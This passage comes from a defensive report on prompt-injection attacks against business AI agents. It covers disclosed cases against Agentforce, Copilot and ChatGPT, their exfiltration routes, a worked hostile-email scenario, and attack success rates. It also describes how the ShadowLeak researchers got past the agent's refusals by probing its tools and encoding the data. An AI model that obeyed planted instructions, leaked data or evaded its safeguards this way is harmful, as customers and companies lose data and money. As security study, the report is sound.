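A separate flaw was that one of Agentforce's standard actions for replying in a Slack thread required no confirmation from the user and didn't make clear who had started the message. A lead containing an attacker's instructions could therefore make a company's own agent post a phishing message, such as a link to a fake login page, in a conversation among colleagues. Staff might well trust such a message from their company's agent, even if they would delete it from an unknown sender. The planted lead also stayed in the CRM, and Antipov points out that every new request about it gave the instructions another chance to work.

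Published accounts differ on when Salesforce finished the repair. Poireault dates the URL control fix to 18 August and treats the matter as settled from then on. In Antipov's and 三村's timelines, Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August and confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages showed who was behind them. It did not confirm the last change, which required the user to approve such posts, until 21 September. The accounts are consistent if the August fix stopped the data theft but Slack posts remained possible without approval for up to another month. The data leak took eleven weeks to fix and the full repair took sixteen, both longer than the repair in 2025.

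### What each fix closed

Salesforce's changes after the two disclosures all deal with what the agent can do once it has accepted a stranger's instructions:

| Change | What it closed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce recovers the expired domain and corrects the list (2025) | Noma's route to its own server | Injection, and addresses that the agent could still produce |
| Trusted URLs (September 2025) | Links and images that lead to unapproved domains | Injection, and addresses that the control failed to recognise |
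| Repaired URL check (August 2026) | The addresses that Zenity used | Injection, and unapproved posts in Slack |
| Slack messages show who is behind them (August 2026) | Posts with no clear origin | Injection, and posts without the user's approval |
| Users must approve Slack posts (September 2026) | Posts that the agent makes alone | Injection, and posts that a user approves by mistake |

It makes sense to restrict the routes by which data can leave the agent, because ordinary code can enforce a list of approved domains and, if written correctly, gives the same answer every time. Nobody has an equally reliable way to control which instructions a model follows. But an agent has many routes for sending data out, and an attacker needs only one that the vendor has missed. Companies can also give the agent access to less data, or separate the part that reads messages from the part that takes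 actions. Either would help even when a route is left open.

### The same attack on other agents

Between ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, Capsule Security published another such flaw in Agentforce, along with one in Copilot Studio, in April 2026, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Attackers could plant text in a public lead form in Agentforce again, or in Copilot Studio's case, in a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. In both products, the text could override the agent's purpose and send data to an attacker's server. Both vendors issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Three security companies had thus published ways to attack Agentforce through its lead forms within a single year.

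Microsoft's record is similar. In 2025, Zenity extracted customer records from a Copilot Studio agent by email, and Sharbat thought the fix was mainly a filter for malicious prompts. Capsule's form attack on the same product followed nine months later. Such a filter has to recognise hostile text by its wording, which attackers can keep changing. Email assistants are still vulnerable too. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three zero-click attacks that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

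### Planted records that change other records

An attacker may gain more by changing CRM records than by copying them. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated this kind of attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, which can update contact details among other tasks. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how an attacker plants records that look like harmless customer cases and waits for a sales representative to ask something like "What are my latest cases?" Zenity's account of the demonstration adds that the attacker's instructions can arrive through the web and email forms that customers use to open a case. The instructions have no effect until the agent reads them, and the agent then corrupts other records.

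In Bargury's demonstration, the agent rerouted customer contacts through domains that the attacker controlled. A representative who looks up a customer and emails a confidential quote to the address on file unknowingly sends it to the attacker. Trusted URLs doesn't prevent this, because the agent never has to produce a suspicious link. The attacker can also reply as the customer, and might ask for a discount or new payment details.

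Changes to CRM data can be harder to notice than theft, because people edit records all day and a new email address for a contact looks routine. HubSpot identifies contacts by email address, so a false address could also put the attacker's messages in the real customer's history. Anyone who investigates later would find what looks like a normal conversation.

### A hostile message from Priya

Suppose the sales team in Manus's example uses a live agent, connected to Gmail and HubSpot, to label incoming mail and prepare replies. An attacker who hasn't broken into Acme sends the team a message in Priya's name. It comes from a private address, but the agent recognises Priya's signature.

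Most of the message is an ordinary enquiry about prices for a second office. Under the signature, in tiny white type, comes a paragraph meant for any software that handles the email. It claims that the two companies have agreed to compare terms, and that the reply should therefore include what other customers are paying. Here is what could happen next:

1. The agent fetches the message through Gmail. The white type hides the paragraph from the representative, but the model receives the words like any others.
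2. It looks up Priya in HubSpot and finds that Acme has an open deal. This is the job it was given.
3. If it accepts the paragraph as part of the enquiry, it searches HubSpot for other customers' deals. HubSpot checks the token and the user's rights, finds both in order and returns the records.
4. It writes a friendly reply that answers the question about prices and includes the other customers' terms. If it has a tool for sending and no approval rule stops it, the reply goes to the attacker.
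5. It labels the message "Active Lead", and the representative sees the label she expected.

The reply in the fourth step goes to the person who wrote in and contains no strange link or image, so a control like Trusted URLs would have nothing to block. In sales, the attacker can also be the rightful recipient of the agent's answer, which makes it hard to stop data from leaking this way without also blocking replies to real customers.

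HubSpot's confirmation step doesn't help with this version either, because it applies when an agent creates or changes records, and in this attack the agent only reads them. If the attacker wrote the paragraph to make the agent replace Priya's email address with the attacker's, the representative would see the proposed change. She might still accept it, since customers do get new addresses.

Two of Manus's techniques for keeping an agent on course could make an attack worse. If the attacker's request got onto the agent's to-do list, the agent would copy it again each time it updated the list. Manus also keeps failed steps in the context, so a hijacked agent whose first search failed might correct the search. Nobody has published a test of either effect in Manus's sales workflow.

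How much the reply can reveal still depends on the HubSpot rights of whoever connected the agent.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

ForcedLeak, SalesBleed, Capsule's findings and Bargury's planted cases were all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the published accounts names a real victim. Noma described the impact ForcedLeak could have "if exploited", and 三村 found no confirmed abuse of SalesBleed in the public material. The OECD entry on Capsule's findings includes text, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, stating that the vulnerabilities were "exploited in practice". The text identifies no attacker or affected company, and the phrase seems to refer to the researchers' own tests.

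The companies that found these flaws sell protection against them, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger. But there is little doubt that the flaws are real, because Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response.

A lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for ordinary break-ins, because there is no stolen password or forced login to discover and the agent's searches look like the employee's normal work. The clearest trace is probably the planted text. In 2025 Noma advised Agentforce customers to check their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions or formatting.

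## What can an attacker do through a connected inbox?

An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to an inbox can steal years of correspondence, get into other accounts that send login codes there, and write to customers from an address they trust. Researchers have demonstrated mail theft several times since June 2025, against Microsoft 365 Copilot and against ChatGPT connected to Gmail. The evidence for the other two harms is less direct and comes mostly from what a Gmail connection allows an agent to do.

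### Why a mailbox is worth more than its messages

Most online services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. If a sales representative forgets her password for a quoting tool, the service emails her a link for choosing a new one. An attacker can use the same procedure:

1. The attacker enters her address on the service's login page and reports a forgotten password.
2. The service emails her a reset link.
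3. The hijacked agent finds the email and passes the link to the attacker.
4. The attacker opens the link, chooses a new password and signs in.

Login codes that arrive by email are exposed in the same way. Timing limits this attack, because reset links expire and codes often last only minutes. If the agent doesn't read the hostile message until its user gives it a task the next morning, the code will have expired. An agent that handles mail as it arrives removes most of that delay. A company can block this attack on its important accounts by requiring a second proof of identity that doesn't pass through email, such as a physical security key.

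The messages are valuable too. HubSpot may record that a deal is worth $40,000, while the mailbox holds the signed contract, the discount and the week of negotiation that led to it. An agent with permission to read mail can search every message, however old.

Customers also trust the representative's address. Mail services check whether a message comes from the domain it names, and a message that an attacker sends through her account passes. The attacker can also reply in a conversation the customer remembers. The usual advice to check the sender's address doesn't help, because the address is correct.

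### From reading mail to writing it

In most published cases, attackers got stolen mail out by having the agent put the text in a web address, which can hold only a limited amount. An agent with a forwarding tool, which Claude's Gmail connector and Google's MCP server both now offer, could send entire messages. Gmail would keep a copy in the Sent folder, where the sales representative might see it, but an agent with the `gmail.modify` permission could move that copy to the trash.

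A hijacked agent that can create Gmail filters could do longer-lasting damage, because a filter belongs to the mailbox and keeps working after the user disconnects the agent or changes her password. A filter is a rule that Gmail applies to each new message, for example by archiving everything from one sender. The agent could use one to hide security warnings, or a customer's replies, before anyone reads them. Using a filter to forward mail is harder, because Gmail forwards automatically only to an address that someone has verified.

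An attacker could combine these abilities to commit payment fraud. Suppose Acme owes the sales team's company for an order. A hijacked agent could answer Priya's latest message with new bank details, using the right invoice number and the representative's usual tone, and then create a filter that archives Priya's replies. If Priya wrote back to ask whether the change was genuine, the representative wouldn't see the question. Criminals have long done this by breaking into mailboxes with stolen passwords, but with an agent they would only need to get it to read their message.

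The harm can also spread beyond the mailbox. When a task loads Gmail, HubSpot and Slack, a hostile email can influence what the agent does in all three. If a consultant has connected several Google accounts to Manus, a message to her personal address could lead the agent to open a client's inbox. The agent could also send the same hidden instructions to colleagues, whose agents would read them in a message from a trusted sender.

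Researchers have made Salesforce's agents change contact details and post phishing messages in Slack, so it is well established that a hijacked agent can change records and send messages. But none of the four inbox attacks below used a mail filter, sent a fraudulent reply or spread to colleagues.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that its discoverers considered it the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI product. An outsider sent one email, and when the recipient later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email as background and follow the instructions inside. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack also got past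 Microsoft's classifier for detecting such instructions. Aim found the flaw in January and waited for Microsoft to fix it before publishing the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published that September, describes an attack closer to the sales team's situation, because the mailbox was in Gmail and the agent came from another company. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources before it writes a report. In the security company's test, a user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The inbox held a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and another from the attacker with instructions the user couldn't see. Deep Research read both and sent the employee's details to the attacker's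 server.

The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the researchers presented the request as the user's own wish. They made progress after they asked the agent about its tools and learned that one could open any web page directly. ChatGPT also displayed some of its reasoning, so they could see where each attempt had failed. Later attempts got the agent to open the attacker's page, but it left out the personal data.

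The researchers solved this by having the agent encode the details first, supposedly to keep them safe. The software that made the web request then handled what looked like a harmless string of characters. This version worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Safeguards that look for names and addresses in outgoing traffic may miss them, because a hijacked model can disguise them before the safeguard checks the traffic.

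Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware expects the same method to work through other connectors and lists HubSpot records among the possible entry points, but it tested only Gmail.

### SearchLeak

In 2026 the security company Varonis found an attack on Copilot that started with a link instead of an email's contents. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains that the link led to a real Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it. The address contained a search query, which Copilot's Enterprise Search treated as instructions and carried out as soon as the page opened.

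The instructions had Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft had two defences against this, and both failed:

- Microsoft's software converted Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but only once Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it appeared and had already requested the image by then.
- A Content Security Policy, the kind of list that failed in ForcedLeak, allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that looks up a picture from its web address, so its servers went to the attacker's address to fetch the image and delivered the email's title in the process.

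Many services put login codes in email subject lines, so leaking a subject line can expose a code. In Taler's example, the attacker's log contains a six-digit security code. SearchLeak also makes timing less of a problem, because an attacker can request a code and immediately send the link in a chat message. Copilot could also search the victim's calendar and company files.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and fixed it. The flaw's severity score was only 6.5 out of 10, which The Next Web attributes to the one click the victim has to make. Needing a click protects a sales team little, because representatives open links from strangers all day.

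### ReLeak

Three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, together called ReLeak, became public on 3 December 2026. The researchers were from the team behind EchoLeak, which had moved to Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email that the victim did not have to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary work question and treated its contents as instructions. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks.

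Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, describes how the data got out:

- **Images:** Copilot put confidential text into an image address. Microsoft's policy restricted what the browser could load, but a trusted Microsoft service then made its own request to the attacker's server.
- **Saved files:** Copilot created a document containing a link that carried the data, and saved it to the company's online storage. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, something on Microsoft's side followed the link, although nobody had opened the file. The researchers thought it was an automatic link check. They got the same result with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
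- **Code:** Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft describes as having no network access. The researchers' code reached an outside server anyway.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) identifies Bing as the trusted service in the image attack. Varonis's account of stolen data passing through Bing appeared in June, and Cato reported another such route to Microsoft within two months. Cato made its reports between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, so the image fix took at least twelve weeks.

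ReLeak was research, although Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a "campaign" in the headline, which suggests that criminals were behind it. According to Simonovich, writing for Cato, the company's AI laboratory discovered the attacks, reported them to Microsoft and published after the repairs. In the introduction, Faisal reports Microsoft as saying that no customers were affected, but the article itself attributes a weaker statement to Cato, that it knows of no affected customers. Cato can't see Microsoft's records of other customers' conversations, so its statement doesn't rule out that someone else used the attacks earlier.

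### Where the data leaves from

In these attacks the stolen data left from either the user's computer or the agent vendor's data centre. It leaves from the user's computer when the browser loads an image, which security researchers call client-side exfiltration. In server-side exfiltration, the agent opens a web page or runs code in the vendor's data centre, so the request never touches the customer's network.

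| Attack | Way in | What sets it off | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | A question to Copilot | Content displayed on the user's screen | By June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Email in Gmail | A request to research the inbox | ChatGPT's browsing tool, on OpenAI's servers | August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | One click | Image on the screen, then Bing's servers | By June 2026 |
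| ReLeak, images | Email | A question to Copilot | Image on the screen, then Bing's servers | November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files | Email | A question to Copilot | Microsoft's processing of the file | November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | A question to Copilot | Code on Microsoft's servers | September 2026 |

A company has some chance of catching data that leaks through content displayed on a sales representative's laptop. Many businesses record the sites that staff computers contact, and some block unfamiliar ones. A request to a domain registered last week could trigger an alert.

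None of this works when the data leaves from the vendor's servers. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the data to the attacker, while the company's network carried only a normal conversation with ChatGPT and the user saw nothing unusual. Radware also found that ChatGPT restricted the addresses of images but did not similarly restrict the pages Deep Research could open, so the attacker could send the data to any address.

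The two attacks through Bing fall between these types. The browser sends a request containing the stolen text, but it goes to Bing, which hardly any company would block. Bing's servers then contact the attacker, and the customer can't see that traffic. A business that decrypts and inspects its staff's web traffic could in principle find the text in the request to Bing, but it would have to know what to look for.

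If a sales team connects Gmail and HubSpot to Manus, any leak would probably happen on Manus's servers, because Manus runs its browser and other tools on its own cloud machines. If the agent opened an attacker's page, that traffic would not pass through the team's firewall. Google and HubSpot would see Manus retrieve messages and records with a valid token, as it does every day. The best evidence of the theft would be in Manus's record of the task, which nobody is likely to read without a reason.

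### When an instruction outlasts the task

A hijacking normally lasts only as long as the hostile text stays in the model's context. The next task starts with a new context, so the attack works again only if the agent rereads the email. But many assistants have a memory feature that saves notes about the user, such as a preferred tone or the name of an important client, and adds them to the context of later conversations. If an attacker can get an instruction saved as one of these notes, it comes back in tasks unrelated to the original email. It also looks like something the user wanted, which can make the model more likely to follow it.

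In 2026, Varonis demonstrated CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The United Nations University (UNU) describes a web page with invisible instructions. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the attacker's instructions in its memory of that user. They remained after the user changed passwords, signed out or switched devices. The user could remove them only in Copilot's memory settings, which few people check. The saved instructions could make Copilot leave information out of later answers or describe a genuine security warning as harmless.

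Changing the password doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker isn't signed in. The saved text is part of the user's profile, and Copilot loads it after any valid sign-in. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack of the same name, found by Varonis, that let the attacker keep control after the user closed the chat. A saved memory can last much longer because it doesn't depend on the original session.

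CoSnitch could also take data from a connected Gmail account, Google Drive and calendar after one click on a link, according to the website Breached.Company. The site found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against real victims, and Microsoft's business versions of Copilot were not affected. Microsoft released its patch on 18 August 2026, eight months after Varonis's report.

The saved instructions in CoSnitch came from a web page, so the case doesn't prove that an email could plant them too. But the model reads both as text, so an agent that can update its memory while handling mail would be vulnerable to the same attack. One message in Priya's name might leave a note in the agent's memory that Acme's quotes should also go to a second address. The agent would then copy the attacker in on quotes for months, even after someone had deleted the message. A team that discovers a hostile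 email therefore has to check the agent's memory, scheduled tasks and sent messages, as well as the mailbox's filters.

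## How often do these attacks succeed?

In tests published since August 2026, attackers got leading models to follow a planted instruction in 0.1% to 10% of cases. Much of that spread comes from the testers' choices about which attacks to use, how many tries to allow and whether an attacker can learn from a failure. None of these tests took place in a working sales inbox.

### How researchers measure resistance

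Researchers test an agent by combining an ordinary task with a planted instruction. For example, they might ask it to summarise the day's email in a simulated account, after adding a message with instructions to forward a login code to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent sends the code.

They also count how often the agent finishes the task it was given. Without this second count, an agent that refused to open any email would get a perfect score.

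Many later tests follow the design of AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It has 97 tasks set in an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. In one, the attacker tries to make the agent forward an email that contains a security code. Software then inspects the simulated accounts to check what the agent did, rather than relying on the agent's own report. In the original tests, the best models completed fewer than two thirds of the tasks even with no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector for planted instructions cut this to 8%.

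AgentDojo's original attacks soon became too weak for researchers to learn much from them. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute tried new attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used tests as saturated, meaning that its latest models scored too well for the tests to separate them. AgentDojo is still used, and a June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, a technology news site, lists it as the test for Meta's Llama models. Newer tests keep AgentDojo's design but use longer tasks and attacks that have already worked on recent models.

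### The figures for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2, gives results from a test that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models from those people had written against leading models in its public competitions. It then tried them on new models in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money.

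A single attempt on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate at 15 tries, 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

Claude's dedicated defences against prompt injection were off in this test. Anthropic left on its general classifiers, which look for dangerous requests and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, mostly in coding, and made little difference to the results because the older model resisted the attacks about as well.

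The results also depended on how the agent worked. When Fable 5.1 used tools, as it would with the HubSpot and Gmail connectors, no attack succeeded within 15 tries. When it worked by looking at a screen and clicking, 4.1% of attacks did. On this evidence, a business that has the choice is safer giving its agent a connector than letting it click through HubSpot's website.

OpenAI tests its models against its own attacks. In its October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Malicious instructions in a stranger's email are an indirect attack, so the second figure is more relevant to a sales team. It means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. In August, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%,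 according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If the two tests are comparable, the success rate fell by about a quarter between the two models.

Google had published no prompt injection figures for its Gemini 3 models when VentureBeat made its comparison in June. Figures for Gemini 4 come from *FrontierBreach*, a test by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services. PromptArmor starts with realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, then plants attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. The attacks' aims include data theft and ransomware.

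| Model | Tester | Attack success rate | Tries | Could attackers adapt? | Product safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 0.1%; 1.0% | 1; 15 | No, attacks written for other models | Injection defences off, general classifiers on |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.4%; 4.8% | 1; 15 | No, attacks written for other models | Injection defences off, general classifiers on |
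| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 2.87% | Average per attempt | Not stated with the score | Not stated with the score |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 2.4% | 5 | Attacks prepared in advance | Not stated with the score |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor | 4.3% | 5 | Attacks prepared in advance | Not stated with the score |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 7.6% | 5 | Attacks prepared in advance | Not stated with the score |
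| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 10.0% | 5 | Attacks prepared in advance | Not stated with the score |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predate OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, its most recent Opus model, describes the model's results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test reported. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

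The table does not reliably show which model is safest. PromptArmor's margins of error are wide, about four percentage points either way for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the difference between those two could be due to chance. The difference between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is too large to be due to chance.

Both outside tests included Opus 5. Gray Swan's attacks on it succeeded 3.6% of the time with ten tries, while PromptArmor's succeeded 10.0% of the time with only five. PromptArmor benefits from showing that agents are vulnerable, and Anthropic benefits from publishing a test in which its own models come first. But the tests used different tasks and attacks, so the results could differ without either company having done anything improper.

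The same model's score can also change between reports. After Opus 5's release, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the model's Gray Swan result as 2.0% after 15 tries. The September system card for Fable 5.1 lists 4.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports in the meantime, which probably explains most of the increase.

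### Attackers who learn from failure

Gray Swan's test reuses fixed attacks that were written earlier, usually with another model in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the model or its defences, sees what fails and changes the wording. Radware's researchers worked this way on ShadowLeak.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. Some used specially worded prompts or extra training, and others used filters, including Google's Model Armor.

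The researchers attacked each defence with a program that proposed a batch of attacks, scored how close each came to working, and altered the best ones for the next round. Depending on the defence, the program chose the changes using calculations from the model's internal values, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding its successes), or a language model that rewrote promising attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with prize money in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

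The automated attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, and the human contestants got past every defence they faced. The near-zero attack success rates originally reported may have been accurate for the attacks each defence's developers had tried, but they were almost useless for predicting how well a defence would withstand an attack designed specifically for it.

Unlike these researchers, a criminal who writes to a sales team can't see the model's internal values, and he may get no sign of why a message failed. But anyone can buy access to the same agent, so he can connect it to a practice mailbox and test messages there until one works, and then he needs to send only that one to the real target.

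Models have become better at resisting attackers who adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's early work on this. One of its attacks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, writes several versions of an instruction, drops those that fail and develops the rest, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. SecurityWeek reported that the attack's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Later in 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 tries in each scenario. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

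OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. It learned through self-play, in which GPT-Red and the models it attacks improve by practising against each other. OpenAI uses the attacks GPT-Red finds to train its products. In August, GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time.

Later defences have therefore resisted attacks better than the 12 from 2025, though most of the evidence comes from vendors who built both the model and the attacker. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* is a harder test because outsiders could target one defence and keep attacking it to win a prize. None of the scores in the table comes from such a test.

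### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, so a low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

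1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is below 100% because some sets of 100 attempts contain several successes and others contain none.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 63% |
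| 3% | 3% | 37% | 95% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight tries and be nearly 100% long before 200. The reported rate after 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

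The formula overshoots because the success rate varies from case to case. Suppose one of an attacker's 100 possible targets always obeys his message and the other 99 never do. His average success rate is 1%, as in the example above. But if he picks one target at random and sends it the message 100 times, his chance of success is still 1%, because repetition doesn't help against a target that never obeys. Most real situations fall somewhere between that 1% and the formula's 63%. Gray Swan's figures for Opus 5 are close to the formula's prediction. From a 0.4% success rate for one try, the formula predicts about 5.8% after 15 tries, and the measured rate was 4.8%.

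An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can instead raise the overall chance of success. If the success rate is 1% for the first 50 attempts, and what the attacker learns from them raises it to 3% for the next 50, the overall chance is about 87%. The formula with a constant 1% may therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker who improves, though it overestimates the risk from one who repeats the same attack against a target that reliably resists it.

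The attacker may also not care which company he hits. Anthropic points out that he can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 1%, he can expect to hijack ten agents, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the agents share a model and a weakness, he may hijack none with one wording and hundreds with another.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that attacks never succeed. By the same arithmetic, if an attacker could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty.

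### Evidence of criminal use

People also plant instructions for AI systems outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons opened an assistant and added a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all ordinary businesses seeking better recommendations. It did not establish how many of the attempts worked. The following month Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported planted instructions on live web pages, including one apparently meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer.

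Microsoft found free software that generates the buttons, so a marketing department can make them without understanding prompt injection. Criminal forums have sold chatbots without safety limits since 2023. These mainly help people write phishing messages and malicious code, so their sale is weak evidence that anyone has hijacked a company's agent.

Confirmed harm is much rarer in the public record. The clearest case involves Cline, an AI coding assistant whose project used an agent to sort problem reports that anyone could submit. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to take over that agent with text in a report's title and reach the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. Days later someone used a stolen credential, apparently obtained through the method Khan described, to release an altered version that installed another program on users' computers.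 A sales agent that reads web forms is exposed in much the same way because it also has to process whatever strangers submit.

Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. To calculate an average, IBM must have attributed some real breaches to prompt injection, which suggests that losses have occurred beyond the few public cases. The figure doesn't show how common these breaches are or whether any involved a CRM. A business can't estimate its own risk by multiplying this figure by OpenAI's percentages, which TechRepublic notes measure success in test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

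### What a live sales inbox adds

To estimate how many incidents to expect from a success rate, a business would also need to know how many hostile messages it receives. The tests can't measure this because the testers plant every attack themselves. Two teams using the same model could face very different risks if one gets one attempt a year and the other gets 50 a day.

In most tests, the harmful result is also clear enough for software to detect, such as the agent sending a security code to an outsider or deleting a file. A reply to the hostile message in Priya's name would be harder to score. The message asked what other customers were paying, and a salesperson might mention another customer's terms in a real negotiation. A tester would need to know what this company allows its staff to disclose, and a general test can't include each company's rules.

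The agent a business uses may also differ from the one tested, so a score for Fable 5.2 is useful evidence about that model but weaker evidence about a product built on it. Anthropic checks tool results for planted instructions in many of its own products, but a company that uses a Claude model through another vendor's agent depends on the checks that vendor has added. That vendor also writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and may change the model without notice.

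Timing also affects whether an attack succeeds. In a typical test, the task runs immediately after the instruction is planted, but a planted lead can sit in a CRM for months. By then, the company may have connected another account or switched to a different model.

The count of completed assigned tasks doesn't show how often an agent wrongly ignores a real customer, which a sales team also needs to know. Priya, for example, might ask the agent to send the contract to her new finance director at an address it has never seen. A more suspicious agent is less likely to obey an impostor but more likely to leave Priya without an answer. Published resistance scores don't measure how often that happens either.

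## What can go wrong without an attacker?

Even without hostile text, an agent with valid access can email the wrong customer, overwrite a correct record or delete mail its user wanted to keep. It may confuse two people, rely on old data, or do more than its user meant. In a test published by Salesforce researchers in December 2026, the best of 16 agents got about 84% of customer-management tasks fully right, and in some of the failures the agent's reply looked fine.

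### Mistaken identity and old records

HubSpot identifies contacts by email address, but people refer to each other by name. If a representative asks an agent to move Priya's renewal to June and HubSpot has two contacts named Priya, the agent may take the first search result without mentioning the second. Companies are just as easy to confuse. Acme's British and American branches might be separate customers with different prices but share an internet domain. A salesperson who deals with both would rarely mix them up, but the agent has only the records it has fetched.

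*AI Test Targeted Real Companies After Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) describes a case outside sales in which an AI security test reached real companies' systems because of a naming mistake. A mix-up in a CRM will usually do less damage, but it can go unnoticed for longer, because a renewal date on the wrong record looks like any other renewal date.

An agent can also find the right customer but act on outdated information. If the copy of HubSpot that Manus built for the sales team is a day behind, the agent may draft a message urging Priya to decide on a deal that Acme signed yesterday.

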